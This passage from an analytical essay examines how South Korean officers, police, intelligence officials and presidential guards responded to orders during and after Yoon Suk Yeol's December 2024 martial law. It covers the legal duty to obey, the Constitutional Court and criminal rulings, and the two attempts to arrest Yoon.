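A better-known explanation is that the investigators stalled. Some ate instant noodles in a convenience store near the commission instead of going in, and one officer turned back at a motorway rest stop because he thought the deployment was unlawful. When a Major Choi expressed disbelief at the orders, Kim Dae-woo, the head of the command's investigation unit, allegedly beat him severely and forced him onto a bus to the commission. All these accounts come from a press release by Lee Gi-heon, a Democratic Party member of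 the Assembly, reported in The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways*. Lee said people had brought the cases to his attention, and he credited the investigators' passive resistance with saving the servers.

Several counterintelligence officials gave police a different explanation for the waiting. They said their orders were to support prosecutors and the National Intelligence Service, who would soon arrive at the commission. The agents waited nearby and left after the vote, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Secure Testimony That 'Prosecutors Also Come to the National Election Commission'*. Prosecutors deny that anyone asked them to come. If these were the agents' orders, though, an agent who was eating noodles outside the commission could have been following them. Some agents may have been glad to be told to wait, but the press release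 alone doesn't show that they disobeyed.

Police say that Roh Sang-won, the retired general who helped the defence minister plan the operation, was forming a separate "Investigation Unit 2", whose first order was to secure the servers. After the proclamation, the minister took the unit's appointment papers, which listed about 60 names, out of an envelope. If martial law had lasted until morning, this unit might have been available to take the servers, in addition to Yeo's hesitant investigators.

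### The arrest list

The trial court found that the defence minister read Yeo a list of 14 people to arrest, including the Speaker of the Assembly and the party leaders. The Constitutional Court described the order as an instruction to locate the 14 so that Yeo could arrest them if necessary. It also found that the targets included a former chief justice and other recently retired Supreme Court justices, and ruled that targeting them put pressure on sitting judges, who could infer that the government might arrest them too.

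Yeo's command acted on the list. According to the trial court, it sent teams whose members understood they were to join police investigators and begin by arresting Speaker Woo Won-shik, Lee Jae-myung and Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party. Kim Dae-woo testified that he wrote down the 14 names on Yeo's orders but did not tell his subordinates to arrest anyone (The Asia Business Daily's *Counterintelligence Officer Testifies*). He said he thought the police would handle the investigation. This testimony protects Kim and is hard to reconcile with what the court found his colleagues had understood.

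Yoon also telephoned Hong Jang-won, first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, to seek the service's help. Hong testified at the Constitutional Court in February 2025 that Yoon had told him to "arrest them all". According to the account that the Assembly's side put to Hong, Yoon also promised the service powers to conduct counterintelligence investigations and told it to assist Yeo's command. Hong remembered a list of about 14 to 16 people and said it had made him think something was wrong, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hong Jang-won Testifies at Constitutional Court, "Yoon Said, 'Arrest Them All'"*.

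Hong seems to have refused by not doing what Yoon asked. Won writes that Hong did not carry out the order because it made no sense, which is a judgement about the order's sanity more than its legality. Hong says he also told his director, Cho Tae-yong, who took no action (The Asia Business Daily's *"Cho Taeyong Detained": Former NIS Deputy Director Jangwon Hong Reveals Inner Feelings*). Cho denied that Hong had reported any plan to arrest politicians, and was later detained on charges that include perjury over that denial.

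Yoon's lawyers have focused on Hong's note of the names. When Hong faced Yoon at Yoon's criminal trial in November 2025, Yoon compared the note's handwriting to a worm, and the prosecution replied that Hong had completed the note with his own annotations (The Asia Business Daily's *Hong Jangwon Faces Yoon for First Time in 9 Months*). Because Hong added to the note, it is weak evidence of exactly what he heard. But the existence of the list does not depend on the note, because Kim Dae-woo separately wrote down 14 names and the trial court found that the minister had read out 14.

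The evidence for what Yoon said on the phone depends much more on Hong's word. Asia News Network's *Former South Korea deputy spy chief at center of 'politician arrest' note* (2025) describes Hong as once loyal to Yoon, so he had no obvious political reason to invent the call. He did have a reason to stress that he had not helped. The Constitutional Court accepted that Yoon had asked for Hong's help and that Yeo had then asked Hong to locate the people on the list. The verdict it read out did not include the words "arrest them all" or any statement that Hong had refused. In May 2026, investigators also named Hong as a suspect over material defending martial law that the intelligence service gave the CIA. He denies the accusation.

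### Tracking the politicians

Yeo also called the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, at about 22:30 and asked him to arrest 15 leading politicians and send more officers to the election commission's three sites, Cho's lawyer, Noh Jeong-hwan, told reporters. When Cho heard that Yeo also wanted the targets' locations tracked, he ordered his staff to refuse. A senior investigator, Yoon Seung-young, raised the request again about 20 minutes later, and Cho still refused, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Ji-ho's Side*.

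Cho could refuse Yeo relatively easily because doing so did not mean disobeying a superior. Another senior police official told the Assembly that he did not believe a counterintelligence commander could command the police chief (The Asia Business Daily's *Head of National Police Agency*).

According to Noh, Yoon used his six calls to Cho that night to demand the arrest of Assembly members, saying that they were violating martial law and that it did not matter if the police arrested them. Noh said that Cho thought this absurd and neither acted on the order nor told his staff about it, but he did not say that Cho told Yoon no. Cho's silence might have protected the members more than arguing with Yoon would have, because nobody below Cho received the order. It also means there may be no witness other than Yoon to what Cho did with the order.

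The third act of defiance Noh counted is less convincing. At the meeting on the evening of 3 December, Yoon had given Cho a sheet of paper listing about ten targets, including the Assembly and media companies. Cho found it absurd, tore it up on his way back and was then surprised to see martial law declared on television. Tearing up the list destroyed evidence of Yoon's plans without stopping any of them. Cho already had riot police ready, and they went on to seal the first place on the list.

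At his impeachment trial, Cho said that Yoon had done most of the talking at that meeting and suggested that he had no chance to speak, Financial News reported. Yoon later telephoned him six times, which gave him other chances to speak.

Cho did grant Yeo's other request. The police sent 211 officers, with 333 live rounds and 11 blanks, to the election commission in Gwacheon and to its training institute, where they guarded the outside while soldiers went in (The Asia Business Daily's *Police Prepared '333 Live Bullets and 11 Blank Cartridges'*). Two days after the declaration, Cho defended the closure of the Assembly by saying that all administrative agencies had to comply once the martial law commander issued a proclamation (The Asia Business Daily's *Police Chief*). He may have distinguished between sealing buildings, which he thought the proclamation required, and seizing people.

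Prosecutors dispute that Cho refused to track anyone. In the case against Yoon Seung-young, they alleged that Yoon Seung-young had told Cho about the counterintelligence command's plans to arrest politicians and obtained his approval. The trial court acquitted Yoon Seung-young because he might have thought he was answering a routine request for support under the martial law manual. The acquittal does not settle what Cho told him. Whether or not Cho refused, the court convicted him, finding that he knew about the arrest teams from Yeo and shared the aim of paralysing the Assembly.

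### Power and water for the media

The courts found that Yoon gave the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, a document with a timetable: the National Assembly at 22:00, the Democratic Party's headquarters and the election commission at 23:00, and media companies at midnight. Under this timetable, the fire service was to cut off the media companies' electricity and water. The targets were the broadcasters MBC and JTBC, the newspapers Hankyoreh and Kyunghyang Shinmun, and a polling agency, according to the charges reported by Financial News.

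Lee telephoned the head of the fire service, Heo Seok-gon, and mentioned a specific media company. He told Heo that police would be deployed at midnight and that he should "cooperate and take appropriate measures" if they made a request, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Media Power and Water Cutoff" Former Minister Lee Sangmin Sentenced*. Heo gave the Assembly much the same account. The words sound almost harmless, and Lee left it to the police to make any request, so an official who wanted to avoid responsibility could tell himself he had only been asked to help another agency.

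Lee denied receiving or giving such instructions. A judge rejected his denial based on other officials' testimony and security camera footage, Newsday reported, and convicted him of taking part in the insurrection and of lying about the order at the Constitutional Court. An appeal court upheld those findings in May 2026. Cho's description of the paper Yoon gave him, which also listed the Assembly and media companies, somewhat supports the finding that Lee received one too.

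The appeal court found that Heo and his deputy passed the order down in less direct terms because they recognised that it was illegal. The finding is valuable because the judges made it while deciding somebody else's guilt, whereas most claims of quiet resistance that night come from the people who say they resisted.

The fire officials' vagueness was one of several reasons the cuts never happened. The appeal court also cited the declaration of martial law coming nearly half an hour late and the Assembly voting unexpectedly quickly. The trial court noted that local fire stations were not ready to carry out such cuts (Financial News' *Lee Sang-min sentenced to 7 years in first trial* (2026)). If the police had come at midnight and asked for the cuts, Heo and the firefighters who received his diluted version of the order would have had to decide whether to refuse.

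### Speaking up or keeping quiet

Staying silent had practical advantages. Yoon could not replace Hong or Cho for disobeying while he believed they might still be acting on his calls. Major Choi spoke up and, if the press release is right, ended up on the bus to the commission. Because the vote came so soon, officials could avoid carrying out their orders by doing nothing until then.

But keeping quiet about an order did not cancel it or warn anyone else. Yeo asked both the intelligence service and the police to find the people on his list, so if an official at one did nothing, Yeo could still try the other. Cho's case shows that an official could also ignore one order and carry out the next.

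An open objection could keep a whole unit from sending troops. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the army's 1st Corps, reported that the declaration was unconstitutional and that the order to set up a joint situation room with the police was therefore illegal. Won writes that the 1st Corps sent no troops, while other corps did. The 1st Corps may have had other reasons, but its commander had her legal opinion when he decided.

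## Could anyone tell that night that the orders were unlawful?

The 1st Corps' legal director judged the declaration unconstitutional that night. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule the same way, and the Supreme Court nearly two years. Most people who received orders on 3 December had no lawyer to ask. An officer could still recognise an order to drag members out of the Assembly as unlawful without knowing whether the declaration was valid, but an order to board a helicopter was much harder to judge.

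### The duty to obey

Article 25 of the Framework Act on Military Status and Service required soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders, according to Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* Civil servants had a similar duty, which The Asia Business Daily's *From Obedience to Conviction* describes as unconditional. The government later moved to abolish the civil servants' duty after 76 years.

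Neither duty was quite unconditional in law. Article 24 of the Framework Act, quoted in the Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018), forbids soldiers to give orders unrelated to their duties. The Supreme Court set a more important limit in 1988, in a case about police officers who had tortured a student to death. It held that a superior has no authority to order a crime and that a subordinate has no duty to carry out a plainly illegal order. Lawyers call such an order manifestly unlawful, meaning that its illegality is plain to the person receiving it, so obeying it is no defence.

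Article 44 of the Military Criminal Act, which KLRI lists under insubordination, makes it a crime to disobey a superior's legitimate order. The word "legitimate" protects a soldier who refuses an unlawful order, but only if a court later agrees that the order was unlawful. South Korean courts have sometimes interpreted the word in soldiers' favour. The Asia Business Daily's *Introduction of Legal Precedents on Insubordination Raises Concerns Over Misperceptions* mentions cases in which ignoring orders to be punctual, air the barracks or limit drinking did not count as insubordination.

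An officer could still lose his career for challenging an order. In 2008 the defence minister told units to keep out 23 books that a student federation planned to send to soldiers. Six military lawyers challenged the directive, and the military discharged one of them. According to the Supreme Court's *2012두26401 전역처분등취소* (2018), that lawyer lost at the High Court in 2012, and the Supreme Court did not overturn the decision until March 2018.

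Martial law also raised the penalties. Under the Ministry of Government Legislation's English text of the *Military Criminal Act* (2021), a commander who refuses to do his duty "without good cause" faces at most three years in prison in normal times, but at least five in an area under martial law. A commander there who abuses his authority to advance or withdraw his unit faces at least seven years, and possibly death. The defence minister's threat at 22:30 to punish insubordination was therefore serious.

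But the same Act punishes soldiers who join an armed uprising. The leader faces death, those who take command face at least seven years, and those who follow blindly face up to seven. A general who misjudged his orders risked years in prison whether he obeyed or refused. He also had no formal procedure for having an order's legality assessed before he refused it; the defence ministry was still considering one in 2026, according to Asia News Network.

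### Who could see which defects

The declaration and the orders that followed had many legal defects, but no one person could see them all.

| Defect | Who could see it | From when |
|---|---|---|
| The cabinet did not deliberate | Ministers at the meeting | 22:22 |
| No minister countersigned the declaration | Ministers and Yoon's staff | 22:27 |
| Yoon announced no starting date, area or commander | Viewers who knew the Martial Law Act | 22:27 |
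| Yoon did not notify the Assembly | Yoon's staff and the Speaker | Later that night |
| The proclamation banned the Assembly's activities | Anyone who read it | 23:25 |
| Yoon ordered soldiers to remove members before a vote | Officers who received the order | 00:31 |
| There was no national emergency | Anyone could doubt it, but only a court could settle it | April 2025 |

The ban on the Assembly's activities was the easiest order to recognize as unlawful. Emergency martial law does not extend to the legislature, and members cannot vote to end it if they are barred from meeting. Seeing this required no inside information and very little legal training. The searches and arrests were harder to judge because the constitution allows special measures on warrants under emergency martial law.

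However, the proclamation came out after many of the orders. By 23:25 soldiers had been in the election commission's computer room for almost an hour, and the special forces had spent more than half an hour asking for permission to fly. Some people who knew the proclamation's contents took them as a reason to obey, including the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, when he sealed the Assembly.

Only the ministers could see how perfunctory the cabinet meeting was. Prosecutors said Yoon first called six of them, then six more after Prime Minister Han Duck-soo advised him to, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026). They charged Yoon with perjury for later testifying that he had meant to hold a proper meeting all along, but the courts acquitted him. The High Court said he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements for declaring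 martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026).

If a colonel had phoned the presidential office to ask whether the cabinet had met, the office could truthfully have said yes. Asking for the signed declaration would have been a better test of whether the orders were lawful, because no signed declaration existed. Yoon's final conviction in July 2026 covered the preparation of a backdated one (Hwang, 2026, *Two years after martial law*). But no account of the night mentions an officer asking for the document.

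Even the Supreme Court's judges disagreed about how much Prime Minister Han had understood, and when. On 19 November 2026, nine held that prosecutors had not proved that, when Han suggested the cabinet meeting, he knew how many troops Yoon would use or that Yoon planned to seal off key institutions. They also noted that Han had voiced opposition to martial law. But once Yoon had overridden his ministers and declared it, they said, Han could clearly see that the declaration might subvert the constitutional order. Three dissenters replied that Han already had the proclamation before the declaration, according to Choi Ki-cheol (2026), in *대법, '한덕수 사건' 파기환송*. If they are right, he could have read its ban on the Assembly about an hour before the soldiers could.

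Soldiers could not easily judge whether there was an emergency. Nobody in Seoul could see a war that evening, and the leader of Yoon's own party called the declaration illegal at once. But a president may know things about North Korea that a sergeant does not, and the soldiers of the 707th had heard that the situation there was serious. The legal test was little help. In January 2026 a committee recommending reforms called the law's reference to "emergencies equivalent thereto" vague, The Asia Business Daily reported.

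South Koreans have sometimes waited decades for a court to decide whether martial law orders were lawful. In October 1979 the government declared martial law in Busan, and a military court later sentenced a man to two years in prison for spreading rumours in breach of the commander's proclamation. He was acquitted on retrial but had died by the time the Supreme Court rejected the prosecutors' last attempt to overturn the acquittal, in *2016도14781 계엄법위반* (2018).

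### The Constitutional Court's ruling

The Constitutional Court held eleven hearings between 14 January and 25 February 2025, according to *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, from the US-Asia Law Institute (USALI). Its decision was 114 pages long, and no justice dissented on the merits, according to ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court upholds impeachment of President Yoon*. The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* contains the summary the justices read out, in English.

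The Constitutional Court first rejected Yoon's claim that no court could review his decision. It said that although declaring martial law may be a highly political act, an impeachment court can still review whether it broke the law. It also held that the case did not lapse just because martial law had ended quickly.

The first of the five grounds was the declaration itself. The justices held that martial law requires an actual serious crisis, and that none had occurred. Yoon could have answered the opposition's impeachments and bills with vetoes and court cases, a suspicion of election fraud was not a crisis, and none of these problems required soldiers. The justices also rejected his defense that the declaration was a warning to the public, because the Martial Law Act does not allow martial law for that purpose and he had gone well beyond a warning by sending in troops.

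The declaration also broke procedural rules. Yoon had briefly explained its purpose to the prime minister and nine other members of the State Council, but he had not told them who the martial law commander would be or given the other members a chance to speak. The justices found it hard to call this deliberation. Yoon had also declared martial law without the signatures of the prime minister and other council members, without announcing when or where it applied, and without promptly notifying the National Assembly.

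On the second ground, the justices found that Yoon had violated Assembly members' rights to deliberate and vote, and their immunity from arrest, by sending troops and police to the Assembly. He had also violated the political neutrality of the armed forces by making soldiers confront ordinary citizens for a political purpose. On the third ground, the justices found that the proclamation violated the Assembly's right to demand an end to martial law, as well as citizens' political rights and their freedom to choose their work. The remaining grounds were the search of the election commission and the attempt to locate former judges.

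The justices then asked whether all this was serious enough to justify removing a president. They said Yoon's belief that the Assembly was abusing its powers deserved political respect, but he should have acted on it by constitutional means. They disagreed only on side issues. For instance, two justices thought an impeachment court could relax the criminal rules on hearsay, while two others wanted to apply those rules more strictly in future.

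The justices ruled on what the president had done. They did not have to decide what a battalion commander should have understood at midnight, and several of their reasons rest on facts the commander could not have known.

### The insurrection case

The criminal case against Yoon, unlike the impeachment, required proof of his purpose. South Korea's Criminal Act defines insurrection as a riot aimed at subverting the constitutional order, for example by using force to prevent a constitutional body from exercising its powers. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court found that Yoon and his defence minister had sent troops to the Assembly to stop it functioning for a considerable time, according to Choi Ki-cheol's *대법, 12·3 계엄 첫 '내란행위' 판단* (2026).

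The leader of an insurrection can be sentenced only to death or life imprisonment (Xinhua, *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon*, 2026). The court wrote that Yoon had damaged the core values of democracy, but it chose life imprisonment because he did not seem to have planned very carefully, had tried to limit physical force, and had caused little violence (quoted in Han Soo-hyun, *'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열*, 2026). The soldiers surely deserve some of the credit for the lack of violence, and Yoon's defence could have been much weaker if they had tried harder to carry out their orders.

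The court also ruled that, to be guilty, the other participants had to share an awareness of the purpose, but it was enough to realise that the operation might subvert the constitution and to go along with it. They could come to share that awareness after the operation had started, so an officer who boarded a helicopter in good faith could become guilty once he understood what the soldiers were there to do.

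In Han's case, the Supreme Court set a more demanding test. The accused must recognise that the constitutional order may be subverted, and must also want that outcome or at least be prepared to accept it while working towards it. Prosecutors must prove this for each act separately. The majority feared that if courts inferred this purpose too easily from an awareness of illegality, officials would learn that it was safest not to suggest a cabinet meeting at all. The dissenters accepted the test but thought Han met it. They wrote that in a self-coup, officials destroy the constitution through what look like normal official acts, so following a legal procedure proves little. The magazine Hankyoreh 21 was harsher, saying in *한덕수 판결, 헌정 파괴의 큰길을 내다* (2026) that the judges had taught officials that they could help with a coup and go unpunished.

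The dissenters have the stronger argument about the cabinet meeting, since Yoon used it to make the declaration look lawful. But the majority had a practical reason for caution, because a minister who hopes to talk the president out of something has to get other people to attend.

Yoon denies everything. In his final statement at his appeal, he argued that sealing off the Assembly for a day and obstructing one vote could not amount to disabling it for a considerable time, and that he had neither the means nor a reason to do so. He said he had wanted to "notify and awaken the public" to a national crisis (Yoon Min-sik, 2026, *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection*). In the first argument, he treats the operation's failure as evidence of its purpose. Martial law lasted six hours because the Assembly held a vote that Yoon had ordered soldiers to prevent.

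The prosecutors want the death penalty for Yoon. They say the trial court took too narrow a view of how long he had prepared and of his aim, which they say was total control of the state (Zhang, *韩国检方再次要求判处前总统尹锡悦死刑*, 2026). The hearings closed on 5 November 2026, and the High Court's ruling is due on 26 January 2027. The 4 December ruling on the drone flights concerned separate charges of benefiting the enemy and abuse of authority (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026).

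The Supreme Court's November judgment does not settle Yoon's guilt either, and the judges warned lower courts against reading too much into it. But they found that there had been no emergency and that martial law was undoubtedly unconstitutional. They also said that Yoon and others had committed insurrection, and the dissenters agreed. An acquittal in January would therefore be surprising.

### What the vote changed

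After the Assembly voted at 01:02, Speaker Woo Won-shik said the declaration was void, but the defence ministry said martial law would continue until the president lifted it.

The constitution's wording supports the ministry's position. The president must lift martial law when the Assembly demands it, but the drafters did not make it end automatically, as they did with his emergency decrees. The Constitutional Court likewise described the Assembly's power as a right to demand that martial law end, and USALI writes that the Assembly called for it to end and the president agreed. On this reading, martial law formally lasted until about 04:30.

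The Speaker could also have defended his conclusion by arguing that the declaration, if unconstitutional, may have been void from the start, so there was nothing to lift. But then it was just as void before the vote, and no officer could get a court to confirm that in the middle of the night. The Constitutional Court's order in April only removed Yoon from office and did not annul martial law, which was long over.

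The Assembly's vote at 01:02 made it easier for people under orders to tell whether those orders were lawful. Until then, an officer might have supposed that Yoon had secret information about an emergency. Once it passed, Yoon had to lift martial law whatever his reasons for declaring it, and anyone with a phone could learn the result. An order to keep obstructing the Assembly, or to gather troops for another attempt, could no longer have a lawful purpose. Yoon may have understood this, since prosecutors say he told Lee Jin-woo that nobody had confirmed that 190 members were present.

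Officers still had to obey ordinary orders, such as to guard a gate or bring their soldiers home. At least in the ministry's view, the harsher penalties for refusing to do one's duty also remained in force for another three and a half hours. The verdict the Constitutional Court read out did not fault Yoon for the delay.

### Should the soldiers have known?

In *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too*, the philosopher Graham Parsons (2025) doubts that ordinary soldiers could have known that the declaration was defective. He writes that the law required them to obey orders unless they were patently illegal, and that the military had no time for a legal review. One could therefore argue that the soldiers had a legal duty to continue the attack on the Assembly.

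Parsons nevertheless thinks they had to refuse to stay politically neutral. He argues that an army that helps a president eliminate his opponents is not neutral, even if the president's orders are not plainly illegal. This differs from how people often understand neutrality, as doing whatever the elected government says. He would allow only passive refusal, by soldiers willing to accept punishment. He admits that soldiers could misuse the principle and that he has not defined its limits very clearly.

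Parsons is right about the early orders. A soldier told to fly to the Assembly and secure the building had no way of knowing that the cabinet had barely met, and guarding a parliament can be lawful. But Parsons is wrong to make the legality of every order depend on the declaration. Even under valid martial law, a president may not have soldiers drag out members to stop them voting. The officers who received that order did not need to know about the cabinet meeting or North Korea to see that it was unlawful. Kim Hyun-tae, who commanded the 707th, told the Constitutional Court that removing members would not have been allowed in any case.

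Some military lawyers carried out a legal review that night. Ryu's opinion came in time to inform the decision on whether the 1st Corps would send troops, although Yeo's lawyers probably gave theirs after the vote. Unlike the generals, soldiers already in a helicopter had no legal staff to consult.

Political neutrality is also harder to apply than Parsons suggests. Yoon had just told the country that he was fighting "anti-state forces", and a soldier who believed him could have seen the opposition as the threat to the constitution. Such a soldier would have thought it partisan to refuse the orders.

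Won also thinks officials should have resisted, but she bases her argument on their professional duties. She asks them to question an order when they have doubts, to use their professional conscience and to do their ordinary work with care. But for people low in the chain of command, she writes, questioning orders is difficult and "not even desirable", except when an order clearly makes no sense.

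Her advice suits people whose work already includes a check. The colonel who controlled Seoul's airspace had to ask what a flight was for, and the lawyers had to say whether a search was legal. It is less useful to a special forces soldier, whose job is to get into buildings when told to. Doing that job more carefully might have got him to the plenary hall sooner. He needed a rule about what he must not do once inside, like the one against tasers and blank rounds that Kim Hyun-tae cited to Kwak.

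Yoo Yong-won, a member of the Assembly, opposes letting subordinates judge whether orders are lawful. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine*, he says that American soldiers leave that question to later legal proceedings, and that it would be better to punish commanders who give illegal orders. His concern is reasonable for an army facing North Korea, where hesitation could get people killed. But if the soldiers had stopped the Assembly from voting that night, punishing Yoon later would not have undone it.

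Neither Parsons nor Won fully describes what Lee Sang-hyun did when Kwak passed him the order to remove the members. Lee had doubts, and by his own account he asked whether the order really came from the president. He does not seem to have asked whether the president was allowed to give it.

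## Why did the presidential guards block the first arrest attempt but not the second?

Lee Sang-hyun had only minutes to think about his order, but the Presidential Security Service (PSS) had days. The court issued the warrant for Yoon's arrest three days before the first attempt to carry it out, and the second attempt came twelve days after that. On 3 January 2025, about 200 guards and soldiers blocked the road to Yoon's residence and kept the investigators out. On 15 January, hardly any of them came outside.

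The police sent far more people to the second attempt but had to overpower almost no one. Most of the guards must have decided beforehand not to resist. The most likely reason is fear of prosecution, though the number of police did a lot to make that fear realistic.

### Five and a half hours on 3 January

Yoon had stayed in the official residence in Hannam-dong, in central Seoul, since his impeachment, and had ignored three summonses from the Corruption Investigation Office (CIO). The warrant was valid only until 6 January. On New Year's Day he told supporters he would fight alongside them to the end, and about 1,200 of them were near the residence on the morning of the first attempt.

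Reports of the size of the arresting party differ mainly because they count different people. About 150 came, 30 from the CIO and 120 from the police. At first 80 went in and 70 police waited outside. Some of those 70 followed later, which probably explains why other counts put about 100 inside. American radio station WYSU's (2026) "dozens of investigators" is consistent with either figure. Another 2,700 police were there to keep rival demonstrators apart. The investigators came from the CIO, not from the prosecutors' office as some accounts say.

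The team entered the grounds shortly after 08:00. The PSS had blocked the way with vehicles, and soldiers of the 55th Security Brigade, an army unit that guards the outside of the residence, stood behind the first of them. The brigade belongs to the Capital Defense Command but takes orders from the PSS at the residence. By about 10:00 the investigators had got past the soldiers. They came within 200 metres of Yoon's living quarters before meeting more vehicles and the human chain of about 200 guards and soldiers. Scuffles broke out, and the CIO said some of the guards were carrying firearms.

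Park Chong-jun, the head of the PSS, personally refused the investigators entry, citing Criminal Procedure Act provisions that restrict searches of places containing official secrets. The court that tried Yoon over the obstruction later held that both arrest attempts were lawful and that Park should have consented, according to Financial News' *Former President Yoon Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison in First Trial* (2026).

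The CIO gave up at about 13:30, saying that the standoff had made the arrest practically impossible and that it was worried about the safety of its people. Accounts of a six-hour confrontation seem to count from the team's arrival at around 07:00.

The police reportedly wanted to arrest Park on the spot for obstruction, but the CIO stopped them. The decision was understandable, because the guards outnumbered the investigators two to one and some had guns. It also meant that guards who had defied a court's warrant went home without being arrested. The head of the CIO had warned that anyone who obstructed the arrest could face charges, but he had not yet acted on the warning.

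The army was responsible for the soldiers' discipline, but the PSS gave them their daily orders. The acting defence minister, Kim Seon-ho, reportedly told the PSS that it should not use the soldiers to stop the arrest.

### A divided agency

Senior PSS officials later testified about what their leaders had said about the investigators. Lee Jin-ha, head of the security and safety division, said the deputy chief, Kim Seong-hun, told him they had to defend the residence at all costs. Lee understood this to be Yoon's order. He also agreed that Kim had said, in effect, that the police had no authority to investigate and that the guards needed to "take down those guys". At a meeting, the head of the bodyguards, Lee Kwang-woo, said that the police were acting illegally and that the guards must arrest them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Security Service Official*. He added that he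 would carry a gun and that the guards needed barbed wire.

Kim Dae-kyung, who ran the PSS support division, testified that after the first attempt Lee Kwang-woo asked for a .38 revolver to scare the investigators with blank rounds, and that Park joined in the request. He also recalled Park telling an Assembly committee in February 2025 that when Park tried to persuade Yoon to appear for questioning, Yoon refused and asked whether it wouldn't be enough to fire a gun just once (The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Said, 'Can't We Just Fire a Gun Once to Prevent Arrest'*). Kim Dae-kyung thought Yoon meant blanks but could not be certain.

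This testimony makes it hard to treat Park as simply the moderate and his deputy as the hardliner. According to Kim Dae-kyung, Park wanted Yoon to cooperate but also wanted the revolver. Yoon's reported remark about firing one shot reached the court through two other people, so it is weak evidence of his exact words. The witnesses also had reason to distance themselves from leaders in legal trouble. Nobody fired a shot, blank or live, during either attempt.

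On 4 January the CIO asked the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, to order the PSS to cooperate, but he gave no such order. On 5 January a court dismissed an objection to the warrant from Yoon's lawyers, and two days later a judge issued a new warrant. The police were also building a case against the guards' leaders. Park went in for questioning on 10 January and resigned the same day.

Kim Seong-hun then took charge of the agency. According to Korean press reports, a staff member argued on its internal network that blocking the warrant was a crime. Kim had the post taken down, but had to allow it back up after colleagues complained. At a meeting that weekend, some middle managers reportedly told him to resign. He stayed in charge, but he would need several hundred people to block the arrest, and at least some of them had said in writing that doing so was illegal.

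Before the second attempt, the CIO wrote to the PSS and the defence ministry. It warned that guards who obstructed the arrest could face criminal charges, lose their jobs and have their pensions cut. It also said that guards who disobeyed an unlawful order to block the investigators would not be penalised. Guards could weigh this assurance against their chief's orders, but the CIO had no say over their careers.

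On 14 January the CIO announced that the army unit guarding the outside of the residence had agreed to let investigators in. The PSS replied that the unit could not give permission without PSS approval. Yoon's lawyers later accused investigators of pressing the unit's commander to hand over his official seal for the consent document, which the CIO denied. The consent may have had little legal force, but if the commander was at all willing to let the investigators through, Kim could no longer count on the soldiers who had formed part of the barrier on 3 January.

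### The morning of 15 January

The police prepared for a siege, assembling about 1,000 officers from Seoul and the surrounding region, including 301 detectives from Seoul's metropolitan investigation unit and 270 officers from southern Gyeonggi Province. One group was to clear the barriers, another to arrest Yoon and any guards who resisted, and a third to take the prisoners away. The police planned to use cranes and tow trucks, hold prisoners in cells at several police stations, and continue until 17 January if necessary.

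Investigators arrived at 04:20. The police announced over loudspeakers that they would arrest anyone who got in the way and would be lenient with guards who cooperated. This time, about 30 members of Yoon's party and two of his lawyers formed the human chain at the gate. A special counsel charged four of the politicians in August 2026, saying that they had physically blocked the entrance rather than merely protested (The Korea Times, *4 PPP lawmakers indicted for blocking investigators from detaining ex-President Yoon*, 2026).

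The Presidential Security Service had put up six layers of barricades. Some police climbed over buses with ladders and cut through barbed wire, while others took hiking trails to reach the compound from behind. By about 08:00 they had reached the inner gate.

The investigators met almost no resistance behind the barricades. Most of the guards had stayed in their standby quarters or taken leave, according to news reports that day, though it is unclear how many did each. They reportedly ignored their leaders' instructions to block the way. A CIO official told reporters that, unlike on 3 January, no guards or soldiers had actively tried to stop the investigators. By one account, Kim Seong-hun had lost radio contact with the other guards. The police also had a warrant for Kim and detained him two days later.

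Taking leave or staying indoors was a cautious way to disobey. A guard on leave had not directly refused an order from his chief, and one who stayed indoors could still come out if the others did. Neither had helped the police, so both would have had an excuse if Kim had won. If he lost, there would be no footage of them lined up against the police.

Yoon's lawyers negotiated with the investigators for the next two and a half hours, and the CIO arrested him at 10:33. In a video, he said that he still considered the warrant invalid and that the rule of law had "completely collapsed". He said that he had watched the authorities break through the residence's barriers and decided to cooperate to prevent "unsavoury bloodshed".

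Both sides had armed people, so Yoon's worry about bloodshed had some basis. But the police were already at the inner gate and his guards were not stopping them. If he had refused to come out, the police would probably have gone in and arrested him. He had stayed inside on 3 January, when 200 people blocked the arrest and the danger of bloodshed was greater.

### The order to delete phone records

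The PSS had been in a similar but quieter dispute in December. It had issued the encrypted phones that Yoon and the military commanders used on the night of martial law, and it ran the phones' server. The server's records could show who had called whom and when, which mattered because Yoon and Kwak Jong-geun, the special forces commander, disagreed about what Yoon had ordered by phone.

Kim Seong-hun testified that Yoon telephoned him twice on 7 December 2024, the day the first impeachment vote failed. Yoon first asked about the rules for secure phones and then how often the PSS deleted the server's records. Kim replied that it was every two days. By Kim's account, Yoon later asked whether they should just leave the phones of people under investigation as they were, and said, "We need to take action." Kim Seong-hun then told Kim Dae-kyung to take "security measures", but denied ordering him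 to delete anything (The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Says "What Is Kim Keonhee?... You Should Call Her 'First Lady'*).

Yoon told the court at the same hearing that the PSS does not delete records every two days and that the call logs still existed. The logs did exist. Prosecutors also produced messages in which his wife told Kim Seong-hun that Yoon was worried about a search. Yoon replied that he had no reason to worry, because it was impossible to execute a search warrant where the commander-in-chief lived.

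The trial court found that Yoon had ordered Kim Seong-hun to delete the records and had meant to obstruct the investigation into himself. It convicted Yoon of giving the order even though nobody had carried it out, Financial News reported. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction on charges that included restricting access to a former commander's call records, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court upholds 7-year prison term for ex-President Yoon* (2026).

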